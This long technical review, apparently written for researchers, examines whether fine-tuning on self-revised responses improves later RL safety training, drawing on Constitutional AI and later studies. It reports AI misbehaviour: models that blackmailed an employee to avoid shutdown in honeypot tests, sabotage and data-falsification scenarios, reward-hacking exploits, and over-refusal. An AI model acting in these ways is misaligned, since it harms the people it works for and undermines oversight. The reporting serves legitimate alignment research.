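Collecting fresh comparisons reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and training much smaller models on its choices. The learned reward models became more reliable with each round, especially when they were trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Gains mostly shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

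The starting model still mattered in this simulation. Restarting each round from the supervised model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if that round had overoptimized. A supervised model is therefore useful as a safe starting point for each round, even when comparisons are plentiful.

New comparisons also do little for exploration. If only 1% of the policy's answers are good, almost all new pairs will contain only bad answers. The team would have to sample many more answers per prompt or write good answers itself, which amounts to adding a supervised stage.

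### How fine-tuning first could hurt

Fine-tuning on revised responses makes similar answers more likely and all others less likely, including good ones. Suppose most revisions refuse and then suggest a support service. The SL-CAI model may then rarely ask what the person is trying to achieve, even if the preference model would score that question higher. Reinforcement learning would start from answers that are better on average but less varied.

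The supervised loss wouldn't necessarily reveal this. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the share of answers in the data to which a model gives less than 1/N of their probability under the data distribution. They prove that best-of-N sampling, which draws about N answers and picks the best, succeeds if and only if this share is low. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the share sometimes rose even as the overall fit to the data kept improving. A team that picks the SL-CAI checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore pick a poorer start for reinforcement learning. The paper acknowledges that the link to reinforcement learning is less certain than the link to best-of-N sampling.

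Reinforcement learning can exaggerate habits the starting model already has. Geodesic, a research group that studies how earlier training shapes reinforcement learning, illustrates this with a policy that has one logit per behavior. The gradient for behavior i is πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If two behaviors earn the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the larger update, which widens the gap between them.

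Suppose a model responds to harmful requests with an explained refusal 30% of the time, a flat refusal 10% of the time and compliance 60% of the time. Both kinds of refusal earn a reward of 1, and compliance earns 0. Under gradient flow, by the time compliance has fallen to 10%, explained refusals have risen to 80% and flat refusals are still at 10%. When compliance reaches 1%, explained refusals are at about 95% and flat refusals at about 4%. If the model had started with 10% explained refusals and 30% flat refusals, it would have become evasive instead, with flat refusals at about 95%.

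This is also the best argument for controlling behavior before reinforcement learning, since the supervised stage lets researchers choose which habit gets the head start. But they may also give a head start to habits they didn't choose, such as a stock phrase that is common in the revisions. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same start can end with different habits when training uses small batches of sampled answers and large steps, depending on which answers happen to be sampled first. Geodesic cautions that toy models don't prove that large language models behave this way.

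In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in real, though small, language models. They pre-trained models from scratch on math solutions in several recognizable formats, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Within about one pass through the training questions, a model typically wrote nearly all its solutions in a single format. This was usually the most accurate format, but in one run a model settled on a format that had been less accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy fell.

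In another run, the chance of a correct answer on a single attempt rose, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end. A KL penalty ten times stronger preserved some of the other formats and kept the 64-attempt score stable, with about the same single-attempt accuracy. Losing this kind of variety probably matters less for harmlessness than for mathematics, because a user gets one answer, and a model that always refuses in the same sensible way is repetitive but safe. The loss is more serious if the one surviving style is poor or spreads to harmless requests.

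A good starting model may also only delay a bad result when the reward is faulty. Geodesic simulates a policy that can either do a task properly, for an average reward of 0.8, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, for a reward of 1. If the policy exploits the flaw rarely enough at the start, it first learns to do the task properly, then switches to the exploit with enough further training. By analogy, if a preference model gives its highest scores to reassuring boilerplate, starting from an SL-CAI model that seldom writes boilerplate would delay the problem. The researchers would still have to stop training in time or correct the preference model.

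Finally, the supervised stage can go too far even when judged only by how it helps exploration. The gradient p(1−p)D is largest when half the answers are good, and it is as small at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.01. At p = 0.99, only 2% of answer pairs would contain both a good and a bad answer. The preference model would then be trained on few examples of the remaining failures, which reinforcement learning is supposed to correct.

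## Experiments that change the starting model

If the theory is right, reinforcement learning from the SL-CAI model should reach a given level of harmlessness with fewer sampled answers than from a weaker starting model. It might also reach a higher final level, or fail less often. An experiment can show one of these benefits without the others. The cleanest test would run the same training, with the same reward, from two starting models. Bai and colleagues report no such comparison, and most similar experiments concern mathematics or chess.

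### Learning curves in the original study

Bai and colleagues plot Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness against the number of reinforcement learning sequences, and they plot the absolute harmfulness score for successive snapshots. The RL-CAI runs start from the SL-CAI model, while the helpful-only and HH runs start from a pre-trained model. Every run used the same prompts and settings, so the curves look like a test of the starting model. But the reward differs as well. The preference model for the HH run learned harmlessness from human labels, and the one for the RL-CAI runs learned it from AI labels. The study covers two of the four possible combinations:

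| Starting model | Human labels for harmlessness | AI labels for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | HH model | not reported |
| SL-CAI model | not reported | RL-CAI model |

A run in either empty cell would have separated the two effects. A team could fill the top right cell in two ways. It could start from the pre-trained model but keep the preference model trained on the SL-CAI model's answers, which would test the effect of the starting point alone. Or it could skip the supervised stage and have another model write the comparison pairs. That would also show what the stage contributes to the preference model, and it is closer to the choice a developer faces.

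The two RLHF runs allow a clean comparison of rewards but not of starting models, since both start from a pre-trained model and use the same prompts. The helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the HH model became progressively less harmful. Changing the preference data was therefore enough to reverse the trend.

The HH run also shows that reinforcement learning can reduce harm without a supervised stage. But its harmlessness Elo fell late in training, probably because the model grew more evasive. This may have happened because a pre-trained model readily produces flat refusals but rarely explains them. Labels that rewarded evasion would explain it equally well, and they could have made the model evasive from any starting point.

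Anthropic changed the starting model once, when it dropped context distillation before RLHF. The researchers remarked that the step had brought little benefit, but they were only comparing it with the much larger gain from reinforcement learning. That doesn't show that runs from the two starting models reach the same level or take equally long, and the researchers give no curves for the comparison.

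### Over-training from a supervised start

Even when reinforcement learning started from the SL-CAI model, too much training made the RL-CAI models overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or led them to add the reassuring boilerplate described earlier. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user "you are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen.

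The remedies Bai and colleagues describe all changed the feedback rather than the starting model. They rewrote principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. They drew from 16 principles when labeling comparisons, which made the preference model more robust than using a single principle did. They also used the feedback model's probabilities as labels instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, which gave much better results.

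For the overconfident variant that reasoned in writing, restricting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and the final range of 40% to 60% helped more. This is probably because a narrower range limits how much extra reward a model can get by making an answer more extreme. For a preference model to match a label of p, its two scores must differ by ln(p/(1−p)), which is 4.6 for a label of 99%, 1.4 for 80% and only 0.4 for 60%.

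The researchers judged most of these changes by reading samples, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The supervised stage may still have delayed the boilerplate, which would be consistent with the theory. Testing this would require another run with the same preference model but a different starting model.

### Safety data in fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a later safety method with the same order of stages. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The company first trains a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then puts the relevant safety policy into the model's prompt, has the model reason and answer, and removes the policy from the prompt before fine-tuning on the reasoning and answers. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that is given the policies.

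The training examples differ from self-revised responses in several ways:

| | Constitutional AI | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|
| When the model sees the rules | After a first answer, as a request to criticize and revise | Before it answers |
| What the fine-tuned model learns to write | The revised response only | The reasoning about the policy and the answer |
| Filtering | None | A reward model with access to the policies |
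| Model that trains on the examples | A pre-trained model | A helpful reasoning model |

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) classifies OpenAI's data as context distillation, the technique that Anthropic had dropped before RLHF. But while Anthropic had distilled an assistant's general manner, OpenAI distilled detailed rules and reasoning about them. A model is less likely to discover such rules by trial and error, so Anthropic's remark is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's fine-tuning was worthwhile.

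OpenAI writes that fine-tuning gives the model "a strong prior for safe reasoning" and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to use its chain of thought more effectively. The safety scores in the announcement are for finished models, so they don't show how much each stage contributed. The full paper includes an ablation that separates the two stages by putting the safety data in fine-tuning only, in reinforcement learning only, in both or in neither. It reports scores for harmful compliance and for refusing harmless requests. The ablation measures final quality, not how much less reinforcement learning the model needs after fine-tuning. It also starts from a capable assistant that already reasons in writing, which is a much stronger starting point than a pre-trained model.

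In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as alternatives. They used the prompts from *STAR-1*, a safety dataset of policy-based reasoning that its creators filtered with GPT-4o. They fine-tuned one version of each model on the dataset's answers and trained another with reinforcement learning, using a reward model to score the answers it wrote to the same prompts.

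The researchers tested safety on two benchmarks. AttaQ contains adversarial questions, and a separate reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench covers risks drawn from regulations and company policies. Its score is the share of requests the model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o. The researchers also used AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to check whether safety training damaged reasoning.

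| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on safety data did best in every column. Its lead on AttaQ is small and could arise because the two reward models score responses similarly. Its lead on AIR-Bench is larger and harder to explain that way, since the judge there is the same model that filtered the fine-tuning data. But neither benchmark penalizes refusals of harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from excess caution.

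These results measure final quality, but they don't test the case where exploration should be hardest, which is a helpful-only model that complies with nearly every request. The DeepSeek model already refused 26% of AIR-Bench requests. If it refused training prompts at the same rate, its initial gradient in the two-answer model would be 0.19D, close to the maximum of 0.25D. Reinforcement learning had plenty of good answers to reward from the start. The main comparison also doesn't include fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, the order that Constitutional AI uses.

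Fine-tuning on poor data could give reinforcement learning a worse starting model than skipping the supervised stage. In the study, fine-tuning on another dataset, SafeChain, lowered Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49.

Fine-tuning also worked much better when the data resembled the model's own writing. STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score but finished below the DeepSeek model, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference. Jia and colleagues point out that STAR-1's answers came from DeepSeek-R1, the model the DeepSeek student had also learned from. As they expected, the student gave the answers a higher probability than Granite did. This is some reason to prefer self-revised responses to answers from an unrelated model, though the two models also differ in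 architecture.

Jia and colleagues also looked for a loss of variety that could hamper later reinforcement learning. They gave the DeepSeek versions identical passages of reasoning and measured entropy, or how uncertain each version was about the next token, at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the reasoning may change direction. On mathematics problems, average entropy was 3.12 before safety training, 2.73 after fine-tuning and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. On unsafe requests, it fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after fine-tuning and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on safety data therefore narrowed the model's choices on an unrelated task more than reinforcement learning did. They didn't run a later stage of reinforcement learning, so whether this narrowing would slow one is a guess.

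The blog post on base models and the *Reflect* experiments both used DPO without first fine-tuning on revised responses, and both found almost no effect. This is weak evidence that the supervised stage is necessary, because one used a small dataset and the other a low learning rate. DPO is also a poor test of exploration because every pair includes a preferred answer, so the model doesn't have to find one itself.

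### Skipping fine-tuning in mathematics

The most direct experiments on skipping the supervised stage are in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints. They then trained each checkpoint in three separate ways: with reinforcement learning alone, with fine-tuning on worked solutions alone, and with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

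They report pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 is. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% on both, while a model with an even chance on every question scores 50% on pass@1 and almost 100% on pass@32. Pass@32 therefore indicates roughly which correct answers reinforcement learning can reach.

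On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training. From 10 billion tokens on, direct reinforcement learning matched fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and it beat fine-tuning alone on pass@1.

A model that starts at 2% can still improve if it samples many answers. Bansal and colleagues drew 32 per question, and if each has a 2% chance of being correct, 48% of groups contain at least one correct answer. But in the early runs, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds failed to improve, and the reported scores come from the seeds that worked. In one failed run, the reward during training looked almost the same as in a successful one, but on held-out problems the model earned little beyond the formatting bonus. A better starting model made training more stable here,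 although a lucky run from a weak start could also do well.

In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues compared sampling 5 and 64 answers per question, including on questions that the model answered correctly at most 8 times in 64. Both settings converged to similar accuracy. The model learned more from each question with 64 answers, but it generally needed less computation to reach the same score with 5. Extra sampling is therefore an inefficient way to compensate for a weak starting model.

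Direct reinforcement learning did less well on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved the model but trailed fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning at every checkpoint. All runs continued until they converged, so the methods differed in final quality, not just speed. A 4-billion-parameter model showed the same gap. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training narrowed the gap considerably.

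That remedy is also a form of imitation, because the added text includes worked solutions. The original pre-training mixture was about 20% mathematics and also included FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. The experiment therefore shows that a separate fine-tuning stage can be unnecessary when pre-training already included similar examples. An ordinary pre-trained model has probably seen far fewer careful replies to requests for help with a crime, which makes harmlessness more like the MATH case than the GSM8K case.

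The result also depends on how many worked solutions per problem the supervised stage uses. The comparisons above used one. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning had the best pass@1 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning alone had the best pass@32. The four revisions per prompt in Constitutional AI probably varied much less than four independent answers would.

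### Variety after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when it started directly from a pre-trained checkpoint. After fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning itself, restricts exploration. They suspect that the fine-tuned model had already been trained on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning refined what it had already learned.

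From 10 billion tokens on, direct reinforcement learning and the two-stage recipe ended with similar pass@32 scores when fine-tuning used one solution per problem. Fine-tuning had already produced most of the gain that reinforcement learning produced in the direct runs. Constitutional AI also reuses some prompts. About 318,000 of its roughly 1.28 million reinforcement learning prompts (25%) had appeared in the supervised stage, so the model could still explore responses to many new prompts.

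For harmlessness, a narrower range of answers can be desirable, because someone trying to misuse a model can ask repeatedly and needs only one harmful answer. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 48%. Variety matters more during training, which requires different refusals for the preference model to compare.

In these experiments, fine-tuning also lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. However, the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of mathematics, and the learning rate was 40 times higher than in reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI mixes in ordinary helpful answers to prevent such losses, so the same drop may not occur there.

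Bansal and colleagues also averaged a fine-tuning update and a reinforcement learning update at each step. This gave the best pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per problem and preserved the model's other abilities, but its pass@1 was lower than with direct reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. They acknowledge a warning from Limozin and colleagues (2026) that some mixed methods looked good only because researchers had compared them with badly implemented fine-tuning. Still, revised responses could in principle serve as examples throughout reinforcement learning instead of only before it.

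### Better starts and faster learning

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured speed more directly. They trained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned each on reasoning traces made of possible continuations, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. They varied the model size and the amount of pre-training but kept the fine-tuning recipe the same.

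Over the range they studied, the score R after reinforcement learning followed a simple relationship:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens and C the computation spent on reinforcement learning, with C₀ a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the score at that reference amount, and g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in computation. Models with lower pre-training loss scored higher at the same amount of reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. Models pre-trained on more tokens also tended to gain more from additional reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84 between T and g.

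This supports the prediction that a model with a better start needs less reinforcement learning. The relationship no longer holds when a model approaches the top of the scale, because it has little room left to improve. The runs for the 20-million-parameter model were long enough to estimate a ceiling. Lower pre-training loss also predicted a higher ceiling for that model, so longer training would not have erased the difference between starting models.

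These results can be reconciled with the success of early reinforcement learning on GSM8K, because training from a weak model can work on an easy task even if it uses computation inefficiently. Bansal and colleagues trained until convergence, while Shen and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found that when the total was small, most of it should go into pre-training. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew.

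Reinforcement learning also affected easy and hard puzzles differently. On easy ones, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already rated as likely. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model rated as likely. In harmlessness training, when good replies are rare, reinforcement learning may similarly make them more likely, but it may also entrench bad habits.

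Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model and found the same pattern across 14 checkpoints. However, they varied pre-training, not fine-tuning. More pre-training makes a model generally more capable, whereas revised responses mainly change how a model uses abilities it already has. Boilerplate can also raise a preference model's score, but not a score based on a chess engine or a correct final answer. The speed advantage probably carries over to harmlessness, but these experiments don't show how large it would be.

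Fine-tuning on the solution moves alone gave better pass@1 than fine-tuning on reasoning traces. In the larger models, though, the traces gave better pass@16, so the researchers used them before reinforcement learning. They did not run reinforcement learning from both versions, so they only assumed that the traces gave a better starting point. A team choosing an SL-CAI checkpoint faces the same choice between single-sample and multi-sample performance.

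Any reduction in reinforcement learning compute must also be weighed against the compute used by the supervised stage. The original learning curves omit this because they count only reinforcement learning sequences. Shen and colleagues use a standard approximation in which generating a token takes 2N operations, training on it takes 6N, and a full reinforcement learning step takes 10N per token. If all four revisions went into training, Anthropic's supervised stage generated about 1.92 million answers, critiques and revisions and trained on about 1.0 million examples. If all these texts are equally long, and ignoring the compute for reading prompts, the supervised stage used about 77% as much compute as one reinforcement learning pass over the 1.28 million prompts.

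The eightfold speedup in the two-answer model would easily save more compute than the supervised stage uses, but halving a single pass would not. Scoring answers with a large preference model would increase the compute needed for reinforcement learning and make the supervised stage easier to justify. A team can also reuse the same SL-CAI model for many reinforcement learning runs, as Anthropic did when it trained RL-CAI models with and without written reasoning in the feedback.

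## Tests on Claude and Gemini models

Anthropic returned to fine-tuning on revised responses after its Claude 4 models did badly in tests of their behavior as agents. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the problem and several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why*. In the best-known test, a model reads a fictional company's email and learns that an employee who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter summary of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*. Two other tests tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model does what the scenario tempts it to do, averaged here over the three tests.

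Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats, but in the honeypots the model acts on its own and uses tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation reverts to what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

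### Advice on ethical dilemmas

The most efficient remedy was a dataset of only about 3 million tokens in which the *user* faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model responds thoughtfully and in line with its constitution. The constitution, once a short list of principles, is now *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its models.

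The pipeline has six steps:

1. The researchers divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. They generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews the draft and improves it, for example by cutting background that a real user would leave out.
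5. Claude answers, under a system prompt that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
6. Claude reviews the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view and rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

In one example, which contains nothing resembling blackmail, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far to loosen a limit on automated defenses. Staff must approve any measure that could affect more than 10% of network capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The assistant declines to recommend a number, because people who know the grid should decide. It suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse and asks whether approval could be faster.

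Steps 5 and 6 are close to the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, but the reviser works from a relevant section instead of a randomly drawn principle. The first answer is also supposed to be good already, whereas in the 2022 work a helpful-only model wrote a harmful first answer. The responses are also more literally self-revised, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data and was then fine-tuned on it. Kutasov and colleagues chose it to write the data because Opus 4 was more prone to misalignment.

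Kutasov and colleagues thus trained a finished assistant, while Bai and colleagues trained a pre-trained model. The advice data therefore only had to correct a fault in a model that was already helpful. However, further fine-tuning can damage an assistant's existing skills, as it did in one of the replications on open models. Kutasov and colleagues do not discuss any test of ordinary helpfulness, so it is unknown whether their training made the model less helpful.

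### The effect of the rewriting step

To find out which steps mattered, the researchers left out one at a time and trained a new model on the resulting data. The table sets these runs beside others that used honeypot scenarios as training data:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Advice, all six steps | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts (step 4) | 2% |
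| Advice, without rewriting the answers (step 6) | 19% |
| Honeypots, the model's own answers filtered for good conduct | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same method with about three times as much data | about 1% |

Leaving out the prompt rewriting made no clear difference, since the resulting rate of 2% is within the error bars of the full pipeline. Leaving out the answer rewriting raised the rate to 19%, and Kutasov and colleagues credit answer rewriting alone with a 19-fold reduction.

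The ratio implies a rate of 1% for the full dataset, although the paper's introduction gives it as zero. With a rate this low, small errors change the ratio greatly, and a true rate of 0.5% would make the same result a 38-fold reduction. The difference of 18 percentage points is large and less sensitive to such errors. Without the rewriting, the dataset barely improved on Sonnet 4's initial 22%.

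This comparison is close to the control that the original study lacked, because the two datasets differ mainly in whether the model revised its answers. It is strong evidence that revision can matter a great deal, at least for this fault. It doesn't show how much of the SL-CAI model's harmlessness came from revision, because the honeypots measure what an agent does on its own initiative, not how it answers harmful requests.

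It is also unclear why the rewriting worked so well. The model that wrote the first answers had already been instructed to follow the constitution. Rewriting with the relevant section in view may have produced better reasons, or a second pass alone may have helped. Rewriting the answers without the constitution, or with an unrelated section, would distinguish these explanations. Delage and colleagues found that using matching legal articles worked better than four ordinary rounds of revision, which is some reason to think the section's relevance mattered.

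### Examples of good conduct and examples with reasons

Before building the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues tried training directly on scenarios similar to the honeypots. They generated tens of thousands of them, sampled the model's own responses and used a judge model to select those in which the assistant did not take the bait. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF was even less effective, probably because that model was a poor judge of conduct in such situations.

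A rough calculation makes the weak result less surprising than the researchers found it. If Sonnet 4 also did what the scenario tempted it to do in 22% of the training scenarios, discarding those runs leaves a set of responses whose KL divergence from the model's ordinary output is −ln(0.78), or about 0.25 nats per transcript. Each transcript is about 3,000 tokens long, so the model would have written nearly all of its text anyway and has little to learn from it.

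In the next version, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt when they sampled the responses and removed them before training. The best set of instructions described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and argues against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. With these responses the rate fell to about 3%. (Anthropic's shorter summary describes this step as rewriting the responses. The technical account, which is more detailed, describes only the added instructions.)

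Two sample transcripts illustrate the difference. The AI behaves well in both, but only the second AI explains at any length why it should. In the first transcript, from the filtered set, an AI that inspects ships' propellers could sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its reasoning on its goals and the rival's failings, then rejects sabotage in a sentence or two. In the second, written under the added instructions, an AI could falsify performance data. It lists its ethical obligations, calls the metric inadequate and decides to say so through proper channels.

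Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The quantity of data doesn't explain the gap, because repeating some measurements with 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results. But the responses with reasons also differ more from what Sonnet 4 normally writes, so each one changes the model more. A fair test of their explanation would need responses that are equally unusual for the model but contain no ethical reasoning.

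Another of their variants suggests that reasons are not the only factor. The researchers placed a system prompt encouraging ruthlessness before highly aligned responses and kept it there during training. This lowered the misalignment rate by more, presumably because the model learned to behave well under pressure to do otherwise.

### Reinforcement learning from four starting versions

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether later training erases the effect of a supervised stage. They prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and gave each the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Three had first trained on synthetic documents about the constitution. Claude wrote these documents to resemble ordinary pre-training text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.

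| Starting version | Documents about the constitution | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic chat and agent data, mainly benign tasks such as math and coding |
| 2 | Yes | The same generic data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality data on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's own values and beliefs |

The researchers evaluated all four during training in three ways: the honeypots, questions about the constitution, and an automated assessment that covers many kinds of bad and admirable behavior. Anthropic reports that the versions that started better aligned "maintained that lead over the run" on all three evaluations. Kutasov and colleagues add that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, and that the earlier training "interacts positively" with it.

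The result can't be attributed to revised answers, because every version with better fine-tuning data also had the documents, and documents can produce a lead without such data. In a separate experiment, a large set of documents and stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, with only generic fine-tuning afterward. Comparing the third version with the second would show what the harmlessness data add to the documents, but the published account doesn't include figures for that difference. It also doesn't specify whether the harmlessness data went through the rewriting step. The experiment lacks a fifth version with revised answers and no documents, which would test the effect of the answers separately.

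The lasting lead also doesn't mean that a better start made reinforcement learning faster. The training environments were mostly chats, while the honeypots test an agent with tools. If reinforcement learning rarely rewards the behavior under test, a weaker starting model has little chance to catch up, so the gap remains. In a scaled-down version of Anthropic's training pipeline, also on a Haiku-class model, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and leveled off early. The theory about rare good answers concerns behavior that the reward affects. Showing the predicted speedup would require measuring harmful replies in chats like those the model trained on.

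The researchers chose harmlessness environments because these seemed most likely to reduce misalignment. This gave the baseline its best chance to close the gap, but the test is also lenient, since nothing in this training should push a model toward bad behavior. Production models also get a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where the reward depends on the result. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

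OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about misaligned or aligned AI before post-training. The misaligned documents made the model less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The documents and the later training both differed from Anthropic's, so the two findings can both be correct. But the fact that an effect lasts through harmlessness training is not good evidence that it will last through every later stage.

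### Gemini before and after later training

If later stages changed little about a model's safety, the supervised stage would be the natural place to intervene. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 update from the company's language model interpretability team, suggests that this is true of Gemini. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.) The researchers took the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned them on Gemini's own data mixture. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The tests covered a wide range of behavior:

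- ODCV, a published benchmark of rule-breaking by agents under pressure to get results.
- Single-prompt alignment dilemmas adapted from the auditing tool Petri. A judge model decided how often each model made the wrong choice and how often it realized that it was in a test.
- Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, and unsafe answers to prompts that are harmful.
- A programming task in which the model must speed up an algorithm and can cheat the script that times it.
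- 50,000 anonymized prompts from free users of Google's AI Studio, with judge models checking the answers and reasoning for unwanted behavior. Many of the cases they flagged are probably false alarms.

The fine-tuned and production versions had "remarkably similar" results throughout, which the researchers had not expected. They caution against applying the finding to other model families and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

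They conclude that most safety-relevant properties come from pre-training and fine-tuning together. The comparison can't show how much each of those stages contributes, because it includes no scores for the pre-trained models alone. Similar scores also don't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning on safety, since it could have improved some habits and damaged others. But these effects would have to cancel out on many different tests, which seems unlikely.

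One reader objected that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case the finding reflects Gemini's training rather than what reinforcement learning can do. The reader also suggested that the adapted Petri tests may miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes. The objection is reasonable, because reinforcement learning has clearly improved safety elsewhere, including in Anthropic's original study.

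The Gemini comparison is also only indirect evidence about revised responses, because the post doesn't say whether the fine-tuning data were self-revised or how Google produced them. Readers asked whether the data included answers from a model with a special system prompt, and whether the data and settings were the same as those used for the production models. If the answers came from an earlier Gemini model trained with reinforcement learning, that training may still have shaped the behavior, with fine-tuning passing on its effects.

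### Replacing answers instead of removing them

A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), supports the idea that models pick up behavior from whichever model wrote their training answers. It examines why deleting bad examples often fails to remove a fault. The faults it covers include blackmail in a version of Anthropic's test and a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026.

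The researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Both faults appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but neither persisted with the dataset's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts were identical, so the answers must have caused the difference.

For 540 prompts, at least one of the two sets of answers involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce blackmail, and doing the reverse prevented it. Deleting the 540 prompts had almost no effect. Prompts that mentioned dates showed the same pattern for confusion about the year.

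Anthropic's results were similar. Filtering out bad conduct lowered the misalignment rate by 7 points, while supplying different answers lowered it by about 19. Revision works better than filtering in such cases because it gives the model new answers to imitate on the prompts where it tends to go wrong.

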